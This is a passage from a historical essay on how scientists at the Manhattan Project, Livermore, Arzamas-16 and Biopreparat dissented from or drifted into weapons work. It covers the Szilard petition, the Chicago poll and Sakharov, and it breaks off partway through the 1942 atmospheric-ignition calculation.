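The physicist Joseph Rotblat had been unhappy at Los Alamos for months before he left in December 1944. He had arrived that January with the British scientists and lodged at first with their leader, James Chadwick. General Groves came to dinner in March and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, that this felt like the betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. The physicist Niels Bohr also warned him of a nuclear arms race after the war.

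The final push for Rotblat to leave Los Alamos came from outside the laboratory. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says that Chadwick, who had moved to Washington, visited in October 1944 and told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. His colleagues did not know this. The date surprised his interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, because the Allied mission investigating German research did not settle the matter until that December. Rotblat was sure of the date, but he was recalling a conversation from 45 years earlier.

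Lamperti calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat thought the most common reason for staying was curiosity. These colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and felt that any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social conscience. He wrote that most of the scientists "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were happy to let others decide.

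Of the reasons Rotblat listed for why his colleagues stayed, only fear for their careers has much to do with isolation, and people in open institutions feel it too. His list is partly guesswork. Once he had said he wanted to leave, security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons, so he had to rely on earlier conversations and on others held long afterward. Because he left alone, he may also have been too harsh in judging those who stayed.

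When Sherwin asked what had set him apart, Rotblat said that he had started work on the bomb in England on his own initiative and felt more responsible than people who had been recruited. He added that any large group is bound to have someone at one extreme. He was also less isolated than most of his colleagues because he reported to a friend in Washington instead of to Oppenheimer. This fits the view that outside information protects judgment, though one man's case cannot establish it.

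Because Rotblat had been ordered to keep quiet, his colleagues did not know why he was leaving. They gave him a farewell party, believing he was going because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He was worried about her, but that was not his reason. CERN Courier reports that he had worked in the cyclotron group led by the physicist Robert Wilson, and adds that the circumstances of his departure were more complicated than his essay suggests. Wilson later wrote that one might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists to leave, and Lamperti notes that Wilson did not know one had.

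### Wilson's meeting

Wilson came closer than anyone else at Los Alamos to starting a protest. His group, from Princeton, had a slightly radical reputation, partly for complaining about things like the lack of sidewalks. He put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", a title that used the laboratory's nickname for the bomb and parodied the solemn talks he had heard at Princeton. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he remembers about 20 people having a "pretty intense discussion" in a very cold building about why they were still making a bomb when Germany was all but beaten.

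Oppenheimer answered that the world should know about the bomb before it set up the United Nations. This persuaded the scientists partly because they distrusted secrecy, a form of isolation, and suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb hidden after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically. They left agreeing that they should build and demonstrate it.

Wilson's memories of this period are not entirely consistent. In the interview he says the group asked why it should continue, but elsewhere he recalled that nobody had suggested the work might be wrong, and that leaving never occurred to him when Germany surrendered. Possibly the group asked the question, found an answer it liked and did not return to it. Lamperti quotes him as saying that "Nobody slowed up a bit" after the surrender. Given his beliefs, he said, he would have liked to stop, and "I can't understand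 why I didn't." The nearest he came to an explanation was that stopping "was not in the air". He later wrote that he regretted not leaving.

Wilson also traveled to Chicago about once a month as a courier to exchange technical news. He heard the scientists there discussing a demonstration of the bomb and, since nobody had forbidden it, told his colleagues at Los Alamos. He thought his own preference for a demonstration might have come from these visits, although he did not know that the Chicago scientists had made a formal proposal. His reports make it harder to argue that the Los Alamos scientists stayed quiet only because they had never heard Chicago's doubts. Still, hearing one courier's reports exposed them to much less disagreement than living among people who disagreed would have.

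### The Franck Report

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, told his staff about this conclusion. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, some of them then formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Nazi Germany. Franck's committee finished its report on June 11, and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it.

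The committee predicted that other countries could have nuclear bombs within ten years. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would horrify the world and make it harder to agree on international controls. It recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to other nations on a "desert or a barren island."

The historian Kirstein (2001) shows in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* that the Franck Report did not oppose using the bomb outright, although many later writers said it did. The report accepted that the United States might use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to Japan. Kirstein also calls its case for a demonstration tactical rather than ethical.

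The Franck Report may have left out ethical arguments on purpose. Thorfin Hogness, who directed the Met Lab's chemistry division, wrote in the University of Chicago Magazine that autumn that the scientists debating the bomb had consistently avoided stressing humanitarian motives and had tried to consider only peace and world stability. Alice Kimball Smith, who studied the episode in the 1950s, thought the scientists who wrote the report were personally convinced by the moral argument. If she was right, they were writing for officials who they thought would listen only to arguments about national interest. A written protest may therefore not fully show its writers' moral views.

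Compton sent the report to Washington with a letter disagreeing with it because he thought delay would lead to more deaths. He, Oppenheimer, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence then advised the Interim Committee that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

### The petition at three sites

Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt to the bomb in 1939. In July 1945 he wrote a petition to President Truman. The first draft, dated July 3, described atomic bombs as a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities." Szilard softened the wording to attract more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan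 had refused them, and then to decide in light of the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab signed it.

Compton later claimed that Szilard's first draft had rejected any use of the bomb and that a lack of support had forced Szilard to soften it. Kirstein compared the drafts and found that both left room for an attack if Japan refused the terms. He concludes that the scientists questioned official policy only modestly, which may slightly understate their objection. The signers wrote that the nation that first used atomic bombs for destruction might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", and they wanted the president to weigh the moral question even if Japan refused. They opposed using the bomb under the conditions they expected, but not under all conditions.

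Szilard sent the first draft of his petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a letter explaining why people should sign. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he argued that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although those Germans could have been killed for protesting. He wrote that the project's scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors, and that because the public did not know about the bomb, the scientists "alone are in a position to form an opinion".

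Eugene Wigner, another physicist from Chicago, brought a copy of the Szilard petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists at the site's research center, the Clinton Laboratories, signed two versions of their own. Eighteen people signed one asking the United States to give Japan convincing warnings of the new weapon before using it. The microbiologist Howard Gest, who had worked there as a young chemist, found at least 67 signatures on the other, including his own. His memoir, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, reprints its text, which called for describing and demonstrating the bomb's power before using it "without restriction". Military authorities then stopped the petition from circulating, on the grounds that it hinted the bomb was nearly ready.

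Oak Ridge also produced a counterpetition, in which the chemist George Parker and his colleague D. S. Ballantine accused Szilard of endangering security and claimed to speak for parents with children at the front. Parker also wrote to Compton, rejecting both a warning to Japan and any political or moral objection to using the bomb at once. So people at the same closed site could come to opposite conclusions about the same petition.

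Nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked Edward Teller to do it, and Teller consulted Oppenheimer. Kirstein writes that Oppenheimer blocked the petition because he thought scientists should not try to influence such decisions, but Gest found that he had talked Teller out of circulating it without formally banning it. Teller later said he regretted taking Oppenheimer's advice, though the historian Martin Sherwin suspected the two men had agreed all along.

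*Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945) supports this suspicion. Teller wrote that he had "no hope of clearing" his conscience and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He doubted that anyone could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the best hope was to convince the public that another war would be fatal, and that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing" for that purpose. He added that scientists had no special right to decide how the country should use the bomb just because they had happened to build it.

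Szilard and Teller drew opposite conclusions from the secrecy around the bomb. Szilard thought the few people who knew about it had a duty to speak for everyone else, while Teller thought they should keep quiet until the government lifted the secrecy and the public could decide. The weakness in Teller's position was that the public could not decide anything until after the first city had been destroyed.

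Szilard gave the signed petition to Compton on July 19 and asked that only someone authorized to open the president's mail see the names. It passed through the Army to Groves, who kept it for about a week. It reached Stimson's office on August 1, while Truman was still abroad, and officials filed it away, so Truman never saw it. The government kept it secret until 1958. Gest quotes an officer who explained to Szilard that if it were released, readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project.

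### What the Chicago scientists voted for

Compton also wanted to know how many of his staff shared Szilard's view, and asked Farrington Daniels, a senior administrator at the Met Lab, to find out. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, explains that eight section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. The 150 voters chose among five courses of action:

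| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most effective, from a military standpoint, at making Japan surrender promptly with the fewest casualties among American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before making full use of the weapon | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before making full use of the weapon | 39 | 26% |
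| 4. Make no military use of the weapon, but demonstrate its effectiveness publicly in an experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the new weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

People often misread this result because options 2, 3 and 4 all contain the word "demonstration". Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, writes that over 80 percent of the scientists favored a demonstration shot that might persuade Japan to surrender. The three options do add up to 83 percent, but the most popular was a military demonstration in Japan, which Kirstein notes was often a euphemism at the time for bombing a wide range of targets. The phrase could also mean a limited attack on a military target. Hogness described one proposal as bombing something important to the Japanese war effort while killing as few civilians as possible, then dropping a second bomb if Japan did not give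 in.

Voters for options 2 and 3 also accepted full use of the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender. Together with supporters of option 1, they made up 87 percent of the vote. Only the 19 people (13 percent) who chose option 4 or 5 opposed any military use against Japan.

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an aide to Groves, erred in the other direction. He added options 1 and 2 and later reported that 61 percent had favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. The sum is correct, but it combines people who wanted to use the bomb immediately with people who wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender first. Nichols also told Groves that the petitions and the poll generally supported the existing plans, although 85 percent of the voters had chosen options that called for a demonstration or restraint before full use.

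The poll left out two units of the laboratory, and about a third of the other academic staff did not vote. If 150 was two thirds of those eligible, about 75 people abstained. Even if all of them had opposed any military use, opponents would have numbered 94 out of 225, or 42 percent. Foreign Policy in Focus' *If They’d Listened to the Scientists* gives the number approached as 250, which would raise this extreme estimate to 48 percent. Most of the scientists asked were therefore willing to see the bomb used in some circumstances. The ballot did not define "military demonstration", so it is harder to settle what people meant by it.

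The Chicago poll also weakens the contrast with Los Alamos. Nobody polled the scientists at Los Alamos, and their silence does not show that they approved of a surprise attack. Wilson favored a demonstration. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, thought the petition was a good idea but believed that the military had already decided to use the bomb regardless, according to the Nuclear Museum. A poll at Los Alamos might have found a similar spread of opinion. If so, the laboratories differed less in their moral standards than in how willing and able people were to state an objection.

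### Explaining the difference

The simplest explanation for the greater dissent at Chicago is time. Chicago had done its main job by 1945 and was losing staff, while Los Alamos was working long days toward a test in July. Scientists at Chicago therefore had more time to write reports and argue about postwar politics. Rotblat's colleagues who wanted to wait until after the test may have postponed the moral question because of the deadline as much as out of curiosity, without ever deciding to ignore it.

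Chicago also had Szilard, who started the petition and sat on Franck's committee. Without him there might have been no petition at any site. But Rabinowitch wrote most of the Franck Report, and most of the 150 people who voted in the poll had not signed anything. Bohr was a persuasive voice at Los Alamos, and Wilson called him "almost the conscience of the project". But Bohr talked mainly about relations between countries after the war and did not ask people to sign a petition.

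Oppenheimer's position as a government adviser does not fully explain how he dealt with the protesters, because Compton held the same position and also recommended military use. Compton still told his staff what the Interim Committee had decided, forwarded their objections and arranged the poll. He described the objections unfairly, but his staff could put them in writing. Oppenheimer joined Wilson's discussion and persuaded people to keep working, and he advised Teller not to circulate the petition. Both directors disagreed with the protesters but treated them differently, which supports the view that leadership matters more than isolation.

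The two laboratories also differed in their mix of staff. Judging by the job titles on the list of signers, at least 12 of the 70 people who signed the Chicago petition worked in biology, medicine or health. People who study what radiation does to living things may have found its victims easier to imagine. The sources lack the numbers needed to check whether such people were more likely than physicists to sign.

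Remoteness and social enclosure are weak explanations, because Oak Ridge was also a closed town, yet at least 85 of its scientists, more than in Chicago, signed petitions asking for a warning or a demonstration. But Oak Ridge's Clinton Laboratories had unusually close ties to the Met Lab. Gest's whole research group had moved there from Chicago in 1943, and a Chicago physicist brought the petition. Living in a closed town seems to matter less if residents stay in touch with colleagues who are asking questions.

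Compartmentation had a clearer effect. The signers at Oak Ridge were scientists who knew about the bomb, while most of the site's workers did not and so could not object. But knowing more did not make objection more likely. The knowledge that Los Alamos scientists gained from their colloquium did not lead them to protest, which fits poorly with the prediction drawn from Bandura.

Fear of punishment doesn't easily explain the difference either. Szilard told his colleagues that they risked little, and he seems to have been roughly right. After the war, the government drew up lists that classified the Chicago signers as "important" or "not important" and recorded when some of them had left. Gene Dannen, who publishes the petition online, suspects that officials used the lists for retaliation. Kirstein agrees that the lists show continued monitoring but found no evidence of a purge. He also notes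 that officials at Los Alamos had threatened Rotblat with arrest if he discussed his opposition. Few colleagues knew about the threat, so it probably did more to keep them from learning of his opposition than to frighten them.

### After Hiroshima

Los Alamos scientists began to organize before the test in July 1945, and the movement grew quickly after the war ended. Wilson wrote in *Co-operation or Chaos?*, in an article reprinted in March 1946, that a handful met at first, then 50, and finally about 500. They called themselves the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. Their executive committee met daily, and their weekly general meetings usually drew more than 500 people. Similar groups formed separately in Chicago and Oak Ridge. Wilson reported that more than 90 percent of the scientists who had developed the bomb belonged to one of the new organizations.

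The groups avoided publicity for two months at the War Department's request. On October 3, the department released a bill that would have put atomic energy under military control and kept much of the wartime secrecy. By October 31, less than three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists from all the major project laboratories had gathered in Washington to found a national federation. Most of the members were young working scientists, according to Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004). Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence did not join.

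After the bombings, the scientists at Los Alamos still lived on the same mesa among the same neighbors, but they now had time, and everyone knew the bomb existed, so they could discuss it with outsiders. The speed of this change suggests that wartime secrecy and the deadline had held them back more than remoteness had. But international control of atomic energy was also an easier cause, because they all agreed on it and could support it without saying that building the bomb, or dropping it on two cities, had been wrong.

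On November 2, shortly after resigning as director, Oppenheimer addressed the association in a speech that Los Alamos has republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He said that he would have liked to talk to them earlier but could not as director, and that confidences from his work as a government adviser had also restrained him. He listed the motives people had given for building the bomb, including fear of the enemy, curiosity and a sense of adventure. He told them the real reason was that it was "an organic necessity", because a scientist could not stop work of this kind. Rotblat had stopped working on the bomb eleven months earlier but had promised not to tell his colleagues why.

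## Moral change in permanent weapons laboratories

Moral drift should be easier to see at Livermore and the Soviet weapons centers, which have operated for decades, than in the short-lived wartime laboratories. But none of the main accounts follows the same staff throughout their employment, so the evidence consists of fieldwork, interviews and memoirs.

Staff at a weapons laboratory are usually more comfortable with its weapons than outsiders are. This may be due to selection, if the laboratory hires people who already approve of the work and those who object stay away or leave. It may also be due to socialization, if people adopt their colleagues' outlook. Only socialization can produce moral drift, because selection doesn't change anyone's views. Good pay and fear of the authorities make the two harder to tell apart, because they can keep people working and quiet whatever they believe.

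### Fieldwork at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson campaigned in San Francisco for a freeze on nuclear weapons. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that the campaign once sent him to debate a Livermore weapons designer at a high school, and that he was shocked that he liked the man. In 1987 he moved to Livermore to study the designer's colleagues, and in 1996 he published the results as *Nuclear Rites*.

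Gusterson writes in *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* that he had no security clearance and could go no farther into the laboratory than the cafeteria. Instead, he shared three houses with laboratory staff, went to church and drank with them, and joined their basketball and baseball teams. His first contact, a designer who had escaped from North Korea, talked for three hours and then gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others.

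This method finds people who are willing to talk, and then their friends, so it may have missed the unhappiest staff. Gusterson also had to take people's word for what happened at work. Yee (1998), in *Nuclear Rites*, notes that the book ends with comments from nine of the people Gusterson wrote about, which gives readers some check on his account.

Most of the scientists Gusterson got to know were liberals, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. About 70 percent were active Christians, mostly in mainstream churches. They talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment, and few said they had come because they wanted to design nuclear weapons.

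One man had opposed the Vietnam War in graduate school, then looked for work when jobs for physicists were scarce. He thought the conventional weapons he designed would actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring war. A teaching page from McMaster University describes another of Gusterson's subjects, a Japanese American warhead designer he called Sylvia, whose aunt had suffered radiation sickness after Hiroshima. Sylvia joined because big weapons frightened her and she wanted to see for herself what was going on. When Gusterson met her, she opposed a halt to nuclear testing and felt that her work protected children.

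These histories are hard to reconcile with political selection, since the laboratory evidently did not hire only hawks. But it may still have selected people who could accept deterrence. Physicists who found the idea repellent presumably never applied, and Gusterson did not interview them.

### Clearances and tests

New staff had to pass a security investigation and then follow secrecy rules every day. In a passage reprinted in Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson argues that this made the scientists feel like a privileged and somewhat isolated elite, bound them to the group and taught them to watch themselves. Some avoided peace activists' meetings for fear of looking suspect, according to *Inside the Bomb Factory*, MIT Technology Review's 1997 review of his book. Secrecy also kept scientists from discussing their work at home, and one wife first learned what her husband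 did when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

Nuclear tests were the scientists' strongest shared experience. A leading designer might spend 18 months preparing for one, working up to 80 hours a week toward the end. If the bomb exploded with the predicted strength, the designer had understood the physics. Gusterson thinks that a successful test also convinced the scientists that people controlled the weapons, and he calls it a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence. The reassurance was poorly founded, since an explosion that matches a calculation does not show how governments will behave in a crisis. Gusterson believes that much of this happened unconsciously, which makes his account difficult to check, and he allows that scientists may simply like experiments.

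In the early years, watching a nuclear test could also turn a scientist against the work. Gusterson compared three scientists who had watched explosions above ground. One found the sight impressive. Another felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons. After 1963 the United States tested only underground, where designers saw little more than needles moving on instruments, so later recruits never had the experience that had driven this man out.

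The weapons scientists also used language that distanced them from the injuries bombs cause. In a 2008 interview, Gusterson told Caldicott, a physician and antinuclear campaigner, that the scientists never called a test bomb a bomb. They called it a "device" and described people it burned as "carbonized". These euphemisms fit Albert Bandura's concept of moral disengagement.

### A different outlook or a lost one?

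Gusterson asked each scientist about the ethics of the work. They repeatedly told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about the ethics and their colleagues did not. He concluded that the scientists did think about ethics, but that the laboratory gave them nowhere to do so together.

This may explain why other observers heard no discussion of ethics, since staff who reason about it only in private will seem to colleagues and visitors not to reason about it at all. For *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. She wrote that the ethics of their work was "never a topic of conversation", a remark Gusterson quotes in an extract published by the Los Alamos Study Group.

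One of Rosenthal's subjects, an engineer at Los Alamos, came close to describing moral drift in herself. In Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*, she recalls that it worried her at first to work on something that could kill people. She decided that somebody had to do it and that she would do it right, though she remembered thinking at the time that this was a cop-out. When Rosenthal met her, she saw no conflict between the work and her Christian principles, but added that "maybe that's because I don't think about them real deeply." She had chosen to do the work, which distinguishes her case from drift, but her worry seems to have faded without any such choice.

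Gusterson would resist calling this a decline. His doctoral dissertation, *Testing times*, treats the laboratory and the local antinuclear movement as rival "regimes of truth" that shaped the people in them, so that scientists learned to be calm about the bomb and protesters learned to fear it. Saying that the scientists drifted assumes that someone else's attitude was the correct starting point, and it is not obvious whose.

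This reading has considerable merit. The scientists could give reasons for what they did, and holding to those reasons was sometimes hard. Some would have refused to work on napalm or land mines. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, Christians among them suffered when churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. Many people outside weapons laboratories also believe the scientists' central claim that nuclear weapons prevent large wars.

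In a review for MIT Technology Review, a writer who had studied another weapons site objected that Gusterson had confused respecting people's accounts with giving up moral judgment. Even people with different outlooks can agree on a duty to avoid causing pain. The reviewer noted that most of the scientists mentioned what their bombs might do to human beings only in passing. This is a better reason for concern than their support for deterrence, because a person can defend deterrence while keeping its victims in mind, and these scientists had mostly stopped thinking about the victims.

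Gusterson also found that most people in the weapons laboratories did not know that the United States had promised, in the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, to negotiate an end to the arms race. One designer told him he was wrong, and Gusterson was so angry that he mailed the man a photocopy of the treaty. The treaty was public, so secrecy cannot explain the designer's ignorance of it.

Gusterson himself may be the best evidence for socialization. He arrived with bad dreams about nuclear war, which later stopped, and he told Dreifus that he had absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb. The laboratory had not hired him, paid him or cleared him, so living among its staff was probably enough to change him. He is only one person, though, and he grew more at ease with the bomb without coming to approve of it. MIT News reported that he had come to see weapons work as "important and honorable",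 but in the sentence it quoted from his book, he attributes that belief to the designer he had debated. In 2008 he told Caldicott that the United States and Russia must be by far the largest violators of the treaty.

### A change of mind about testing

In the late 1980s, Livermore's official position was that nobody could be sure aging weapons were reliable without exploding some of them. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person at the laboratory who disagreed in public. According to Gusterson's essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, Congress and the White House stopped testing in 1992. At a meeting the following May, one of the laboratory directors volunteered that they could manage without tests if they got the same resources as before. The government agreed to a program of simulations and experiments that cost $4.5 billion a year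 at first and later more than $8 billion.

Within a decade, the laboratory's staff went from insisting that nuclear tests were essential to agreeing that they were not. The change was too fast for staff selection alone to explain, though selection may have helped, since MIT News reported that the older scientists were the ones who still wanted explosions. New computers and lasers also gave people genuine technical reasons to reconsider. But each consensus suited the laboratory's budget at the time, which suggests that people in a closed institution can come to believe what serves its interests without lying.

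### Sakharov and the Installation

After the war, Andrei Sakharov, a young theoretical physicist in Moscow, turned down two invitations to leave pure research. In 1948 he was assigned, without being consulted, to a group designing a Soviet hydrogen bomb. That fall a KGB general invited him to join the Communist Party. Sakharov refused, saying he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people. He escaped punishment because the project needed him.

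Andrei Sakharov worked with total dedication. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes his memoirs, where he says that the physics was superb but that what mattered most was an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". He believed that the world would be safer if the Soviet Union matched American power. Edward Teller believed that American weapons would make the world safer, and Sakharov later called their positions in those years practically mirror images.

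In 1950 Sakharov moved to the closed city of Arzamas-16, which its physicists called the Installation. According to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*, he had an enormous salary and half of a comfortable cottage, while the surrounding villages were extremely poor. Prisoners from a neighboring labor camp built the city, and every morning Sakharov saw them pass his curtained windows, followed by guard dogs. After the first successful test of his design in 1953, the state gave him a large cash prize, a car and a country house. It later assigned him two armed KGB officers, who lived next door, partly to prevent "undesirable contacts".

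When Stalin died in March 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife that he was thinking of the dead man's humanity. He already knew about the torture and the arrests, and soon blushed to remember the letter. He explained that he had given so much to the cause that he was "unwittingly" creating "an illusory world to justify myself". This is an unusually clear first-hand description of moral drift. Sakharov knew about the crimes but had a reason not to dwell on them, which anyone heavily invested in an institution might share.

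*Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) recounts the test that Sakharov said completely altered his thinking. In November 1955 the Soviet Union exploded a much more powerful bomb than its earlier ones, and unusual weather bent the shock wave back toward the ground, killing a young soldier in a trench and a two-year-old girl in a shelter. At dinner that night, Sakharov gave the first toast, hoping that their devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. After a silence, a senior officer answered with a crude joke implying that the scientists should make the weapons and leave others to aim them, an arrangement Sakharov had known about but now felt.

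Two years later, the head of the Soviet program asked Sakharov to write an article denouncing an American plan for a "clean" bomb that would leave less fallout. Sakharov later acknowledged the influence of scientists abroad, including the chemist Linus Pauling, who were already warning about fallout. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he estimated that radioactive carbon from a single one-megaton clean bomb would kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years. That is less than one death a year worldwide, and no doctor could identify the victims. The estimate assumes that even the smallest dose does some harm. Like Teller, most of his Soviet colleagues considered the tests practically safe. Sakharov thought it took "an extreme lack of imagination" to ignore suffering because it was out of sight.

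Sakharov tried to change policy from inside. In an autobiographical essay in the New York Review of Books, he describes passing a note to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at a meeting in 1961, warning that new tests would restart the arms race. Nobody else at the meeting openly objected. Khrushchev put the note in his pocket and told everyone at dinner that he would be a slob if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov went back to work and led the development of the most powerful bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October.

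In 1962 Sakharov spent weeks trying to stop a large test that he considered technically useless. When he threatened to resign, the minister replied, "We're not holding you by the throat." The test went ahead, and Sakharov put his face down on the table and wept. He stayed at the Installation for six more years, partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in some future crisis. He had some reason for this hope. That same year he had brought the minister a friend's suggestion to ban tests everywhere except underground, and in 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that did so.

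Sakharov's dissent grew out of his work. He knew how many bombs the country was exploding, and he had the skill to estimate the number of victims and the rank to telephone Khrushchev. He also thought that staying out of the Party had let him see the system somewhat as an outsider. Isolation probably delayed his dissent, since he published his first paper on fallout nine years after his recruitment and did not encounter the manuscripts and friends that drew him into wider politics until the mid-1960s.

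This account relies heavily on Sakharov's own memory. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Edward Geist, who had examined a collection of Soviet project documents, wrote that the memoirs are not always reliable. Sakharov was also an exception, since most of his colleagues at the Installation stayed on without protest.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and soon afterward set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian supplier of medicines and vaccines. It did supply some, but it also developed weapons. Ken Alibek, a military doctor, rose to be its second-in-command before he emigrated to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he recalls a KGB officer telling him at the start of his career that a treaty forbade such weapons, but that the Americans, who had also signed it, were lying.

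*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes layered cover stories. The public heard that the work was civilian medicine, some of the staff heard that it was defense against germ attack, and a smaller group knew the truth. Many employees therefore knew of nothing to object to. Those who did know the truth could justify their work by pointing to the Americans' supposed cheating. The book also examines evidence that American intelligence had fed Moscow false information, which may have made the claim of American cheating more believable.

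The United States had in fact given up its biological weapons program in 1969. Alibek says he was convinced of this only in December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation, and he resigned soon afterward. But the Soviet Union, which could have punished him for leaving, also collapsed that December. He also had an interest in presenting himself to American readers as having been deceived, and specialists dispute some of his other claims.

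### Pay, promotion and the cost of leaving

Much of what kept people in these institutions had nothing to do with isolation. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who became an internal critic in the mid-1970s, ranked pay, job security and pensions high among the reasons people stayed. He also reports in *At Peace With The Bomb* that people who did not share the managers' view of the Soviet threat did not rise to senior positions. Selective promotion of this kind could give a laboratory hawkish leaders even if most of its recruits were liberals, but open institutions also pass over their dissenters. DeWitt himself turned against the arms race after about 18 years at Livermore, so a long stay does not always bring people into line.

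State pressure was far stronger in the Soviet Union than in the United States, where a scientist who spoke out risked a stalled career. The Installation fired the mathematician Mates Agrest mainly for his open Jewish observance, and Sakharov put the family up in his Moscow apartment. When Sakharov defended imprisoned dissidents in 1967, the ministry demoted him and cut his pay by nearly half, according to Time's *Sakharov*. The following year, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, the ministry removed him from secret work.

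Secrecy also made leaving harder. Livermore staff might be unable to show a new employer what they had done, and Gusterson said that they had "mortgaged their careers". Rosenthal heard the same at Los Alamos and Sandia, where one man told her that the longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave. Designers who burned out at Los Alamos usually moved to another division rather than leaving. Scientists who know they cannot easily leave have a reason to reconcile themselves to the work, much as Sakharov reconciled himself to Stalin.

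A lack of contrary information had more varied effects. Livermore's staff heard plenty of opposing arguments, and in 1982 police arrested more than a thousand protesters at the laboratory's gates, but most of the scientists were not persuaded. Deterrence, the justification for their work, is a prediction that no visit to a foreign laboratory could have settled. At Biopreparat, the justification was a factual claim about another country, which the staff could not check because of secrecy on both sides.

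## How closed sites judged physical danger

Physical danger is a firmer test of a group's judgment than a question like whether to accept deterrence, on which nobody can prove a weapons designer right or wrong, because events eventually show whether the group estimated a hazard correctly. Staff at closed sites judged some hazards very well and others badly, and sometimes the same people did both. Alvin Graves, a Los Alamos physicist, survived a radiation accident in 1946 and was later scientific director of a 1954 test that contaminated inhabited islands.

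### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, Oppenheimer met a group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could start a fusion reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide violently enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough, this energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too.

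Bethe dismissed the idea that a nuclear weapon could set the planet on fire almost at once, but Arthur Compton was horrified. He later said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked through the problem in a report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained energy faster than it lost it. The energy gained each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

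gain = ½ N ⟨σv⟩ Q

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy one reaction releases. The brackets mean an average over all the speeds that occur at a given temperature.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose values that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, which gave a target area of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) and that all of this energy stayed nearby. These assumptions gave an energy gain of 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV (1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees).

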